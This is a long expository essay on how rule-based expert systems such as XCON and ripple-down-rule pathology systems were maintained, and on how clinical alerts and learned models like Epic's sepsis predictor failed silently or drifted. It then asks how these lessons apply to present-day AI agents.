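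McDermott had already grouped R1's rules by subtask, but OPS did not enforce the grouping. If Digital had split 6,200 rules into 20 modules of 310, and rules in different modules could not affect each other, the number of pairs of rules that could interact would have fallen from 19 million to under one million. Real modules have to share some facts, since the choice of cabinet affects the length of a cable. The benefit therefore depends on keeping the shared facts few and well defined.

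Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME while Digital was still writing the new version, so they could judge only its potential to make maintenance easier. The 1980 rewrite had cut the rule base by a third. The late-1980s redesign had produced no such reduction by September 1988, when XCON had more than 10,000 rules.

### Why experts' explanations made poor rules

GARVAN-ES1 was an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests for the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney. Its developers found that there was always one more important change to make, even though thyroid disease changes far more slowly than a catalogue of computer products. *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999), a review of research on the subject, cites their experience as evidence that a rule base may never stop needing changes, even in a stable field.

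Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced GARVAN-ES1's problems to the way experts explain themselves. They argued that experts justify their decisions but never report how they reached them. The justification varies with the context in which somebody asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but it can fail when a knowledge engineer turns it into a general rule.

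The pituitary gland releases more of the hormone TSH when the thyroid produces too little thyroxine. A pathologist who is asked why a report should mention an underactive thyroid might answer "because TSH is high". That is a good answer for this patient. The pathologist doesn't add that the patient takes no thyroxine tablets, because nobody in the conversation supposes otherwise. But the rule "if TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid" will also apply to patients who take tablets, and for them a high TSH suggests that the dose is too low. An instruction that a company gives an agent after a single complaint can fail in the same way.

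McDermott's experience with R1 supports the general idea, although "never" is a strong claim to base largely on one system. His experts swore they had told him everything relevant to two subtasks, so he wrote these as fixed procedures instead of rules. The experts turned out to be wrong, and the rewritten version used about 25 rules for the same work. But McDermott learned much of the basic task from two manuals and a few days of teaching. The knowledge experts could not state in advance was mainly about exceptions.

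### Ripple-down rules

If exceptions come to light only when the system makes a mistake, it makes sense to design the system around correcting mistakes. Compton and Jansen proposed doing this with ripple-down rules. When the system gets a case wrong, the expert leaves the old rule alone and adds an exception beneath it. The system stores the case together with the new rule, as a record of the context in which the expert gave that justification. A small, made-up tree for thyroid reports might look like this:

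- If TSH is high, report an underactive thyroid. *Stored case: Anna, who has high TSH and takes no tablets.*
  - Except that if the patient takes thyroxine, report that the dose may be too low. *Stored case: Ben, who has high TSH and has taken thyroxine for a year.*
    - Except that if the patient began taking it less than six weeks ago, report that it is too soon to judge the dose. *Stored case: Carla, who has high TSH and has taken thyroxine for two weeks.*

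When Ben's results arrived, the tree had only the first rule, so the system reported an underactive thyroid. The pathologist rejected this and entered the correct report. The system then displayed Ben's case beside Anna's and prompted the pathologist for a feature that distinguished them. Both patients had high TSH, so the pathologist chose the thyroxine. The new exception does not match Anna's case, so her report stays the same.

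Carla's case later matched the first rule and then the exception, so the system reported that her dose might be too low. The pathologist compared Carla with Ben and added another exception, because blood levels take some weeks to settle after a patient starts treatment. In this version of the method, each case moves down the tree as long as exceptions match, and the system reports the conclusion of the last rule that matched.

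The comparison with stored cases is a small regression test, which re-runs cases with known correct answers after a change to see whether the change broke anything. The test can be small because a new exception affects only cases that reach the rule above it. An exception that a pathologist adds under "TSH is high" cannot change the report on a patient with low TSH. The maintainer in the disk-drive example had no such limit on which cases a change could affect.

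The method protects only the cases that somebody has stored, so a patient whom the old rule handled correctly may still get a worse report after a change. It also leads to repetition. For example, thyroxine also matters when TSH is low, because the dose may be too high, and the pathologist has to write that exception separately. McDermott's rewrite removed this kind of repetition from R1, but ripple-down rules leave it in place, on the assumption that nobody needs to understand the whole tree to correct one report.

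A change in the correct answer is harder to handle. If the laboratory decided to wait eight weeks instead of six before judging a dose, a stored case from week seven would have the wrong answer, and the regression test would fail a system that gave the right one. Menzies calls the general difficulty the recursive maintenance problem. If people use one body of knowledge to maintain another, they have to maintain the first one too, and he found that most research ignored this.

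#### PEIRS and its successors

From 1991 to 1995, St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney used PEIRS, a system based on ripple-down rules, to write comments on chemical pathology results. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book that promotes the method, describes the system. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports, and a pathologist then checked them. It had about 200 rules when it went into use and about 2,000 by the end. A chemical pathology registrar (a doctor training in the specialty) built the rules, so the hospital avoided the handover from developer to maintainer, where many of the systems in Gill's survey ran into trouble.

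PEIRS still went out of use, because the hospital brought in a new information system that could not send cases to a program like PEIRS and receive comments back. PEIRS's method of upkeep could correct wrong comments but could not deal with changes in connected software.

Members of the PEIRS group then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the technique to laboratories. Its customers use more than 800 rule bases at over 90 sites to produce more than 28 million patient reports a year. The largest rule base has about 16,000 rules, more than XCON had in 1988. Pathologists add the rules themselves after a few days' training.

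One laboratory added 3,000 rules over eight years. Its pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 100 hours, or two minutes per rule, which agrees with the company's own figure of a minute or two. XCON's maintainers had to change about 3,000 rules in a single year, and Digital trained people for a year to do that job.

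The comparison makes ripple-down rules look better than they should. A comment on a blood test is a short conclusion about one case, while XCON built a configuration in about a thousand steps, and an error in one step could affect later ones. According to speculation in the appendix, another firm, Erudine, may have found the method harder to apply because some of the old business software it wanted to replace had very complex outputs. Many of the figures come from Pacific Knowledge Systems, in which Paul Compton, the method's main developer, owns a small stake. The two-minute figure covers only writing a rule, and someone first has to notice that a comment is wrong. A pathologist checked every comment from PEIRS, but Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers now issue over 80% of patient-specific reports without human validation.

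Hand-written rules sometimes coped better with new conditions than methods that learned from data. IBM researchers compared several ways of cleaning up Indian street addresses. All of them did about equally well on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but ripple-down rules did much better than the rest on addresses from all of India. The appendix suggests that this is because the rule writers understood what an address should look like, while the learning methods relied on statistical patterns in the training data.

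### AT&T's structured descriptions

AT&T took a different approach with PROSE, which configured telephone equipment and processed its first order in August 1990. Wright and colleagues, who built it, knew about XCON's difficulties. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, at close to 40% to 50% a year. This suggests that most of the yearly change came from the products, and that AT&T could not have avoided it by choosing a different kind of program. It could still hope to reduce the work each change took.

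PROSE kept its product knowledge as structured descriptions of equipment. One describes a shelf that can handle up to 224 telephone lines of a certain type. The shelf has seven slots, which line cards and monitoring cards have to share. Two simple rules go with the description:

- The number of line cards is at most 7 minus the number of monitoring cards.
- The number of line cards equals the number of lines divided by 28, minus the number of common cards (which supply power and connections).

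Suppose a customer wants all 224 lines, with one common card and one monitoring card. The second rule requires 224/28 − 1 = 7 line cards, but the first allows only 6. PROSE reports that the combination is impossible and leaves the user to decide what to give up.

In XCON, one rule could prevent another from running, whereas PROSE applied every rule attached to a description to every item that fit it. Each rule narrowed what the item could be, and a conflict between two rules showed up as a contradiction. The software made similar checks when AT&T's developers loaded a new version of the descriptions, so it often caught inconsistencies before anyone placed an order.

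Salespeople used the same descriptions to get prices, engineers to design installations, and clerks to check orders that customers had put together themselves. When AT&T made sweeping changes to its first PROSE product, developers updated the descriptions once and all three groups had the new version. Before PROSE, staff had copied information from the official engineering drawings into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often fell out of date.

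The drawings gave PROSE an advantage over GARVAN-ES1 because they already showed which parts could go together, and AT&T's engineers had to keep them correct whether or not PROSE existed. Consistency checks cannot catch every error. If a maintainer enters 8 slots for a shelf that has 7, and nothing else in the knowledge base depends on the true number, the software will accept it. The checks also could not help with timing. Developers had to have new descriptions ready by a product's sale date, which they did not control, so they still needed early warning from the designers.

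Wright and colleagues were confident that this design let them keep up with the products, but they were writing about their own program less than three years after its first order. McDermott had been similarly pleased, after R1's first year of use, with how easily rules could be added to it. When XCON was seven years old, Soloway and colleagues warned that it was becoming harder to change.

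## How did deployed systems fail without anyone noticing?

Every maintenance method described so far, from R1's problem reports to ripple-down rules, starts when somebody notices a mistake. At Digital, technicians usually noticed, because they built a computer from each of R1's diagrams and could see when a cable was missing. Other systems gave advice that nobody checked so directly, and some were wrong for years.

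### Why rules fail silently

A rule base gives no warning when it lacks a rule for a case. An existing rule can also stop firing without warning if somebody changes a code that one of its conditions refers to. Either way, the user sees no output, just as when the case does not call for a rule.

Suppose a reminder should appear for one patient in 50. A doctor who sees 100 patients a week should then get two reminders a week on average. Even if the rule works perfectly, the chance of a week with none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so a week without reminders is not unusual. A hospital with 200 such doctors should produce about 400 reminders a week. A week with none across the hospital would almost certainly mean that the rule had broken, but no single doctor sees the hospital's total.

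A rule can also match when it should not. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, by Compton, Preston and colleagues, gives the example of the "pregnant male", in which an expert system concludes from laboratory results that a male patient is pregnant because nobody gave it the rule that only women become pregnant. The paper marks the story "apocryphal?", so it may never have happened. It still illustrates brittleness well, because the system would print this diagnosis in the same form as a correct one. Testing before deployment offers limited protection. Compton and colleagues point out that a good test result means errors will be rare, but doesn't show which errors will occur, or when.

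They tried to build in a warning. For each path through the rules, their program stored the values it had seen in earlier cases, and it flagged any new case with a value outside that record. If every earlier patient on the path to "pregnant" had been a woman, the value "male" would have triggered a warning. When they rebuilt 600 rules of a medical system with this method, it flagged every case that the system got wrong, but it also gave unnecessary warnings in about 40% of cases. In larger tests on other data, the method missed some errors. It checked each value separately, so it could not detect an odd combination of ordinary values. Expert systems could therefore have warned of some of their errors, but only if experts were willing to check many correct answers.

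### Why hospitals have to stand in for companies

Almost no records of silent failures survive from the companies that used expert systems in the 1980s. Gill asked why systems fell out of use, and Digital counted the problems that its staff reported. Neither approach would reveal that a system had produced nothing when it should have produced something. The best evidence comes from hospitals, whose electronic record systems contain hundreds of if-then rules that remind doctors to order a test or warn them about a drug. These systems log every alert, so researchers can find out when an alert stopped firing.

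Even there, the evidence is recent. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found only two earlier reports of similar failures, both more than 20 years old. (This is Adam Wright, a specialist in medical computing, and not the Wright who worked on AT&T's PROSE.)

Hospital alerts are an imperfect substitute because most consist of a single rule, so they reveal little about errors that build up over a long chain of rules, as they could in XCON. Doctors can also carry on without an alert, whereas staff at an assembly plant would soon have noticed if R1 had stopped producing diagrams. Hospital data may therefore exaggerate how easily a whole expert system could fail unnoticed, though they are a fair guide to what could happen to one of its rules.

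### Four failures in Boston

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, can damage the thyroid. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had an alert that suggested a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40.

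At first the change made no difference. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got the new code, but the alert did not apply to them until they had taken the drug for a year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped treatment and patients with the new code took their place. Anyone who had tested the alert on existing patients just after the change would have found that it worked.

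Wright discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the record system for a study comparing several systems. The alert failed to appear for test patients who clearly needed it. The hospital corrected the rule the next day, but the fault had lasted more than three years. From the trend before and after, Wright and colleagues estimated that the alert should have fired 33,293 times in that period. It fired 23,519 times, or 29% fewer. The number of patients affected was smaller than the number of missed alerts, since the same alert can fire several times for one person.

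The team then graphed all 201 active alerts and found that another had stopped completely. It reminded doctors to give two-year-olds the lead test that Massachusetts law requires. The alert did not fire for 850 days between 2009 and 2011, and the team estimated that about 177,000 reminders were missing. Similar alerts for children aged one, three and four kept working normally.

Staff were supposed to log every change to a rule, but their log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable. To find the cause, the team had old backup tapes restored and compared versions of the rule from before and after it stopped firing. Somebody had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should match. The software treated such conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. Perhaps a knowledge engineer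 had meant to edit a different rule. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording it, so the problem had been over for some time when the team discovered it.

The other two failures in Boston produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. In one, a software upgrade meant to tidy up the code caused about 859,000 unwanted alerts within a few days. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests. In the other, after a server restart, an outside service that sorted drugs into classes stopped listing any drugs as antiplatelets, the class that includes aspirin. Doctors then received alerts recommending antiplatelet drugs for heart patients who were already taking them. The alert fired 94,343 times in 19 days, nearly four times the expected number, and the hospital needed weeks to find the cause of these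 alerts.

Whether a fault of this kind goes unnoticed depends partly on where it falls in the rule. Many reminders have the form "if A and not B", such as "if the patient takes amiodarone and has not had a thyroid test". If the software no longer recognises A, the alert disappears, and the fault can go unnoticed for years. If it no longer recognises B, the alert fires for patients who don't need it, which can cause a flood of complaints. The amiodarone code belonged to A, and the antiplatelet class to B. When one hospital's laboratory renamed its thyroid test from "TSH" to "TSH3", an alert there began to fire for patients who had just been tested.

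Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions when software developers and the people in charge of patient safety did not. In those cases, the problem was that the information had not reached anyone who could change the rule.

### How common were such failures?

The Boston hospital had written its own record system, so its problems might have been unusual. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, looked for similar faults at Oregon Health & Science University, which used a widely sold system from Epic. They examined five years of data on 226 alerts and found 21 with suspicious changes in how often they fired. Eight of the changes had an innocent explanation, nine remained unexplained, and four were definite malfunctions that no user or analyst had noticed.

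| Alert | What changed | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the standard order form for enoxaparin, a blood thinner | A new drug list contained the real entry for the drug, not the dummy entry that triggered the alert | Fell from 60–100 a month to fewer than 10 | From mid-2015 |
| Give the flu vaccine before the patient goes home | Staff switched the alert off after the flu season and forgot to switch it on again | None fired | Winters of 2011–12 and 2014–15 |
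| Record the height of patients with blood cancers | The clinic named in the rule no longer existed in the record system | None fired | After March 2014 |
| Check the medication of patients with coronary artery disease | Somebody edited the list of drugs in the rule | At least doubled, from about 200 a month | From October 2010 |

The third alert mattered because doctors need a patient's height to calculate many chemotherapy doses. The last alert shows that extra alerts can also go unnoticed if the increase is modest. The edit should have made that alert fire less often, and the pharmacy specialists involved could not explain why it fired more.

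The 226 alerts had four malfunctions in a combined 8,300 months of activity. At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would expect slightly more than one malfunction a year, or nearly four if all nine unexplained changes were also malfunctions. Both figures leave out alerts that never worked, because the researchers looked for changes over time, and an alert broken from its first day may show none.

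Faulty clinical alerts turned out to be common. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* describes 68 malfunctions that Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered from 14 US sites through interviews, an online survey and alert logs. In 37 cases, the alert was faulty from the start, usually because someone had designed or entered the rule wrongly. The other 31 alerts worked at first and failed later. The causes included new codes for drugs or tests that nobody had added to the rules (ten cases), new kinds of value, such as weights in kilograms where a rule expected pounds (six), and trouble with outside services (four).

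Of the 68 malfunctions, 33 made an alert fire when it should not have, and 18 stopped one that should have fired. Most of the rest displayed the wrong text or suggested the wrong action. Missing alerts were probably a larger share of the true total, because users reported more than half of the 68 cases, and they are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one. At one hospital, a connection fault cut off advice on ordering scans for four days. Alerts dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero and nobody complained, but automatic monitoring caught the fault. Doctors often override alerts, so some may not have minded losing these.

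Wright and colleagues' 2016 study also surveyed hospital executives in charge of medical computing. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Eighteen blamed software upgrades for some of them, and eighteen blamed changes to codes or data fields. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small and came from a mailing list, where people who had had trouble may have been more likely to answer. But they could report only malfunctions that somebody had found, so the survey may also have undercounted them.

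None of these studies measured harm to patients. Some evidence of harm comes from *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, which examined late diagnoses in the US health system for military veterans. One clinician had asked to be notified only about abnormal test results. For one laboratory test, the software had no cut-off value for "abnormal", so it sent no notification, and the clinician missed an abnormal result. In other cases, staff used inactive radiology codes, which also failed to trigger notifications.

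Hospitals have not eliminated the problem since. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, all related to how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or on the skin.

### Ten years of thyroid tests

Alert logs show how often a rule fired, but not how often it was right. To measure drift directly, researchers need many cases over a long period, each with a known correct answer. The Garvan Institute in Sydney, where GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests, had 43,472 such cases from late 1979 to early 1990. In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton used a program that learned rules from one part of this data and applied them to other parts.

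They divided the cases by date into eight blocks of 5,434, each covering about 16 months on average. The program learned a set of rules from each block. The table gives the percentage of diagnoses that five of these rule sets got wrong in later blocks.

| Rules learned from | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 | Block 7 | Block 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
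| Block 2 | – | 5.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 11.7 |
| Block 3 | – | – | 8.2 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Block 4 | – | – | – | 6.3 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Block 5 | – | – | – | – | 3.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The rules from the first block were wrong on 4.3% of the next block and 14.1% of the fifth, after which their error rate stopped rising. The rules from the fifth block did as well on the last block as on the sixth. Most of the damage seems to have come from changes in the middle of the period, since steady aging would have made the error rate climb steadily in every row.

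A finer analysis supports this. The program learned from the first 500 cases and diagnosed the next 500, then learned from the first 1,000 and diagnosed the next 500, and so on. Each block of 500 cases represents about six weeks' work. Errors jumped in 1984, even though the rules were up to date, then fell below 2% in the most recent years. Gaines and Compton link the jump to new procedures that the hospital introduced when work on the expert system began, so the project itself may have caused some of the drift.

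GARVAN-ES1's developers kept correcting its rules by hand, so these figures show how the data changed rather than how the system performed. But they suggest that an unmaintained system would have kept printing a diagnosis for every patient, and that its reports would have looked the same whether 4% or 14% of them were wrong.

### Did models that learn from data do better?

Rules learned from data were not much more accurate than a human expert's on the thyroid cases. In one comparison, programs and an expert each built rules from 8,000 cases, and researchers tested the rules on 1,514 others. The expert's rules got 2.8% wrong, and those from two learning programs got 2.7% and 2.3% wrong.

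The programs' advantage was speed. One of them learned a full set of rules from about 9,500 cases in less than three minutes, so a laboratory could have replaced its rules as often as it liked. However, a program can relearn only from recent cases for which somebody has supplied the correct answers, and it can use only the facts already recorded about each case. A human expert correcting a mistake could add a new kind of fact that the database had never included.

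Statistical models also fail differently from rules. A rule that doesn't match produces nothing, while a model that calculates a score nearly always produces one, even if an input is missing or its meaning has changed. Its failures are therefore more likely to be wrong numbers than missing ones, and a slightly wrong number can be just as hard to notice as a missing one.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested how such models age. They combined 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices with each of four standard types of model, making 128 pairs. In each simulated deployment, they trained a model on a year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They divided its mean squared error on the later data by its error when new, so a result of 2 meant that the error had doubled.

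Vela and colleagues found that models got worse over time in 91% of the pairs of model and dataset, even though they had deliberately chosen data without sudden changes and models that worked well at first. Some models deteriorated gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network did well for about a year before its errors grew quickly, while a simple linear model remained accurate throughout. In other pairs the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors became much larger, which would not show in an average. The 91% includes mild cases as well as severe ones, and it comes from simulations without the retraining that a careful company would do.

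#### Epic's sepsis model

The best-studied example is Epic's model for estimating a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the weights in the model's formula were fixed, so it did not adapt to each hospital's patients.

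Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results that varied between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

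*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases at the standard setting and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Two-thirds of the patients with sepsis got no alert, so on a doctor's screen they looked the same as patients who were not at risk.

This was more brittleness than drift, since the model did badly in new hospitals and not only after years of use. Its design may also have inflated its scores in Epic's own tests, because one of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which often means a doctor already suspects an infection.

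In 2022, Epic released a second version that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic had also changed the type of model, so the study cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of local adjustment. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients became ill within the first hour and had no blood count yet.

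The new version still needed local checks. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss many patients without seeing any error message. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 were still using the original, nearly three years after its replacement came out.

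## Do agents differ too much for the history to apply?

Epic's sepsis model had no hand-written rules, and it still performed poorly in some hospitals outside Epic's own tests. Replacing rules with learned parameters therefore does not fix every weakness of expert systems, though it does fix some. Anyone predicting from the history has to work out which ones it fixes.

A past failure predicts a future one only to the extent that its cause is still present. Nokia's developers, for example, had trouble with the suppliers of specialised AI computers. That problem doesn't apply to a shop that runs its refund agent on a language model rented over the internet, because the shop buys no such computer. PEIRS is more relevant. It went out of use because the hospital using it changed its information system, and the refund agent also depends on an order system that somebody may replace.

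Causes can also weaken without disappearing. The systems in Gill's survey had a half-life of just over three years, which equals ln 2/λ for a yearly loss rate λ of about 0.22. If the causes of loss act independently, λ is the sum of their separate rates. Removing the causes behind half of λ would double the half-life to a little over six years, unless new causes added to the sum. Without a rate for each cause, the formula can't be used to make a forecast for agents, but it does imply that removing one cause, even a well-known one, may lengthen a system's life only modestly.

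### Which causes are still present?

| Cause of trouble | Status for agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Special hardware | Gone | The supplier runs the hardware |
| No general knowledge | Mostly gone | Training supplies it, though unevenly |
| Knowledge entered by hand | Weakened | The company still has to write down its own policies and exceptions |
| No learning in use | Weakened | An agent can keep notes, but the model itself usually stays fixed |
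| Poor connection to company data | Weakened | Tools reach the data, but connections can break |
| Staff who leave | Remains | The reasons behind an instruction may leave with its author |
| Shifting priorities | Remains | A better model does not change what a company wants to do |
| A changing world | Remains | Products, prices and laws still change |
| Opaque and variable reasoning | New | Nobody can trace an answer to a rule, and the answer may vary |
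| A model that the supplier can change | New | The company may not control when it changes or how |
| Actions without a person in between | Mostly new | Most expert systems advised somebody who then acted |

The hardware problem was specific to its time. Senator describes how workstations designed for AI, from firms such as Symbolics, lost out to general-purpose machines, which had far more customers. Language models also need special chips, but some of the world's richest companies now make them, and the chips work alongside ordinary computing equipment.

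General knowledge has made the largest difference. A language model can handle many cases for which nobody wrote an instruction, because it can draw on everyday facts, such as that men do not become pregnant or that a house can be too hot in summer. But its competence is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model). Both are technical jobs inside one company, and a manager could not easily have guessed which would go badly. Agents are therefore brittle less often than expert systems were, but their failures may be harder to predict.

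A company still has to supply knowledge about its own affairs. A model's training data may already include the fact that thyroxine tablets change the meaning of a thyroid test, which GARVAN-ES1's developers would have had to write as a rule. But the shop still has to tell the model that one wholesale customer may return goods late. Senator adds that nobody has curated the internet text used to train models, so some of what they learn may be wrong. Finding the model's errors replaces part of the knowledge engineer's old job.

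Learning in use has improved less than it may appear. If an employee corrects the refund agent, the agent can save a note and follow it the next day, which XCON could not do. But someone then has to maintain the note like any other instruction. A note saying "This courier takes ten days" may stay in memory long after the shop has changed couriers.

Expert systems were also often separate from the databases where companies did their main work. Senator gives the example of an airline reservation that several people handle over several days. The database connects their work, so an AI system is of little use unless it works closely with the database. Agents usually get this access through tools, but a changed date format or a renamed field can cause problems with any of them.

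Losing staff should do somewhat less damage to agents than it did to expert systems, because a successor can read English instructions more easily than OPS rules. But if an instruction says only "never refund gift cards by phone", the successor cannot tell whether it is a legal requirement, a precaution against fraud or a reaction to one angry customer, and so does not know when it is safe to delete. XCON's rule about the top of the disk cabinet also did not state its reason.

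#### What expert systems did not have

Nobody can trace a language model's wrong answer back to a rule, as knowledge engineers did with expert systems. Agents are also harder to test because they can respond differently to the same case. Suppose an agent handles a certain kind of complaint correctly 90% of the time. It will probably pass a single test, while 20 runs give an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88). One run was usually enough for a rule base, because the same facts led to the same answer.

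The supplier's control of the model adds a source of change that Digital never faced. The remaining cause, which is only partly new, is the removal of the person between the advice and the action, such as the technicians who worked from R1's diagrams. If a clerk would have caught nine out of ten wrong refunds, removing the clerk multiplies the uncaught errors by ten, even though the agent is as accurate as before. Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers already send out most of their patient-specific reports unchecked, but those systems write comments, whereas an agent may also pay money or change records.

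### How a boom can end

Senator distinguishes three endings. In disillusionment, the technology cannot meet inflated expectations, so funding disappears and companies shut down pilot projects. This is roughly what happened to expert systems. In realism, enthusiasm falls slowly as people learn what the technology can do, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did.

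Senator thinks a slow deflation is far more likely than the extremes, though he does not rule out an explosion. He draws several lessons from the 1980s, including that researchers should be careful about their claims and that business problems should determine the choice of technology. He also acknowledges that the scale is much larger now. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, roughly 250 times his estimate for expert systems in 1985.

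The three endings concern investment and research, which can follow a different course from the systems already in use. Agents would need upkeep under all three. A disillusioned company might keep an agent running after its sponsor had left, and a company during an explosion would have many more agents to maintain. So even if the history is a poor guide to the boom, it could still be useful to someone who runs an agent.

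### The case for slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, however capable it becomes. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be small.

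Kapoor and Narayanan argue that inventing a method, building products that use it and getting those products adopted are separate stages, each with its own speed limits. In May 2026, they wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that a new capability has little economic effect until people have built products, changed how organisations work and dealt with regulation. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan used the electrification of factories as a precedent. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was fairly simple, but most of the benefit came later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors.

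The slides also report that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They estimate that this would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, or a quarter of the share of hours. These figures predate today's agents, so they are better evidence that a technology can have many users but little use than of how much AI is used now.

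Senator describes a similar case from the 1980s. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even a good diagnostic program did little for a doctor's overall productivity.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept this view as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than capability does. In a Substack note, Narayanan pointed to programming. He said that AI wrote nearly all of the code at many companies, yet they still needed engineers, released software only moderately faster, and had no clear evidence that users were better off. He also mentioned worries about how easy the code was to maintain.

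If adoption is slow because organisations are slow, the organisational causes on Gill's list probably still matter. But the claim that adoption is slow is about a whole economy, and we can't infer from it how long a particular agent will last. Many companies adopted expert systems quickly and then could not keep them going.

### The case that capability is growing too fast

The opposing argument is that expert systems improved slowly, and only through their owners' work, while agents improve rapidly whatever their owners do. XCON's rule base took more than two years to double, and adding rules did not necessarily make the system more capable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the most widely cited measurements of agents.

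METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its staff give a model many tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the results. In a simple form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is one half. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, this is a measure of difficulty. It is not the length of time for which a model can work alone, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

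The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

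Forecasters have had trouble predicting how quickly agents improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model measured about 12 hours, and she considered her forecast much too conservative, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That estimate had a wide uncertainty range, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that were hard enough. November's estimate of 27 hours came from a different set of tasks, but it is close to her original forecast.

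*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical analysis of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, gives the trend some support. Tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. All the growth since March 2025 is above 30 minutes, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks does not exaggerate it.

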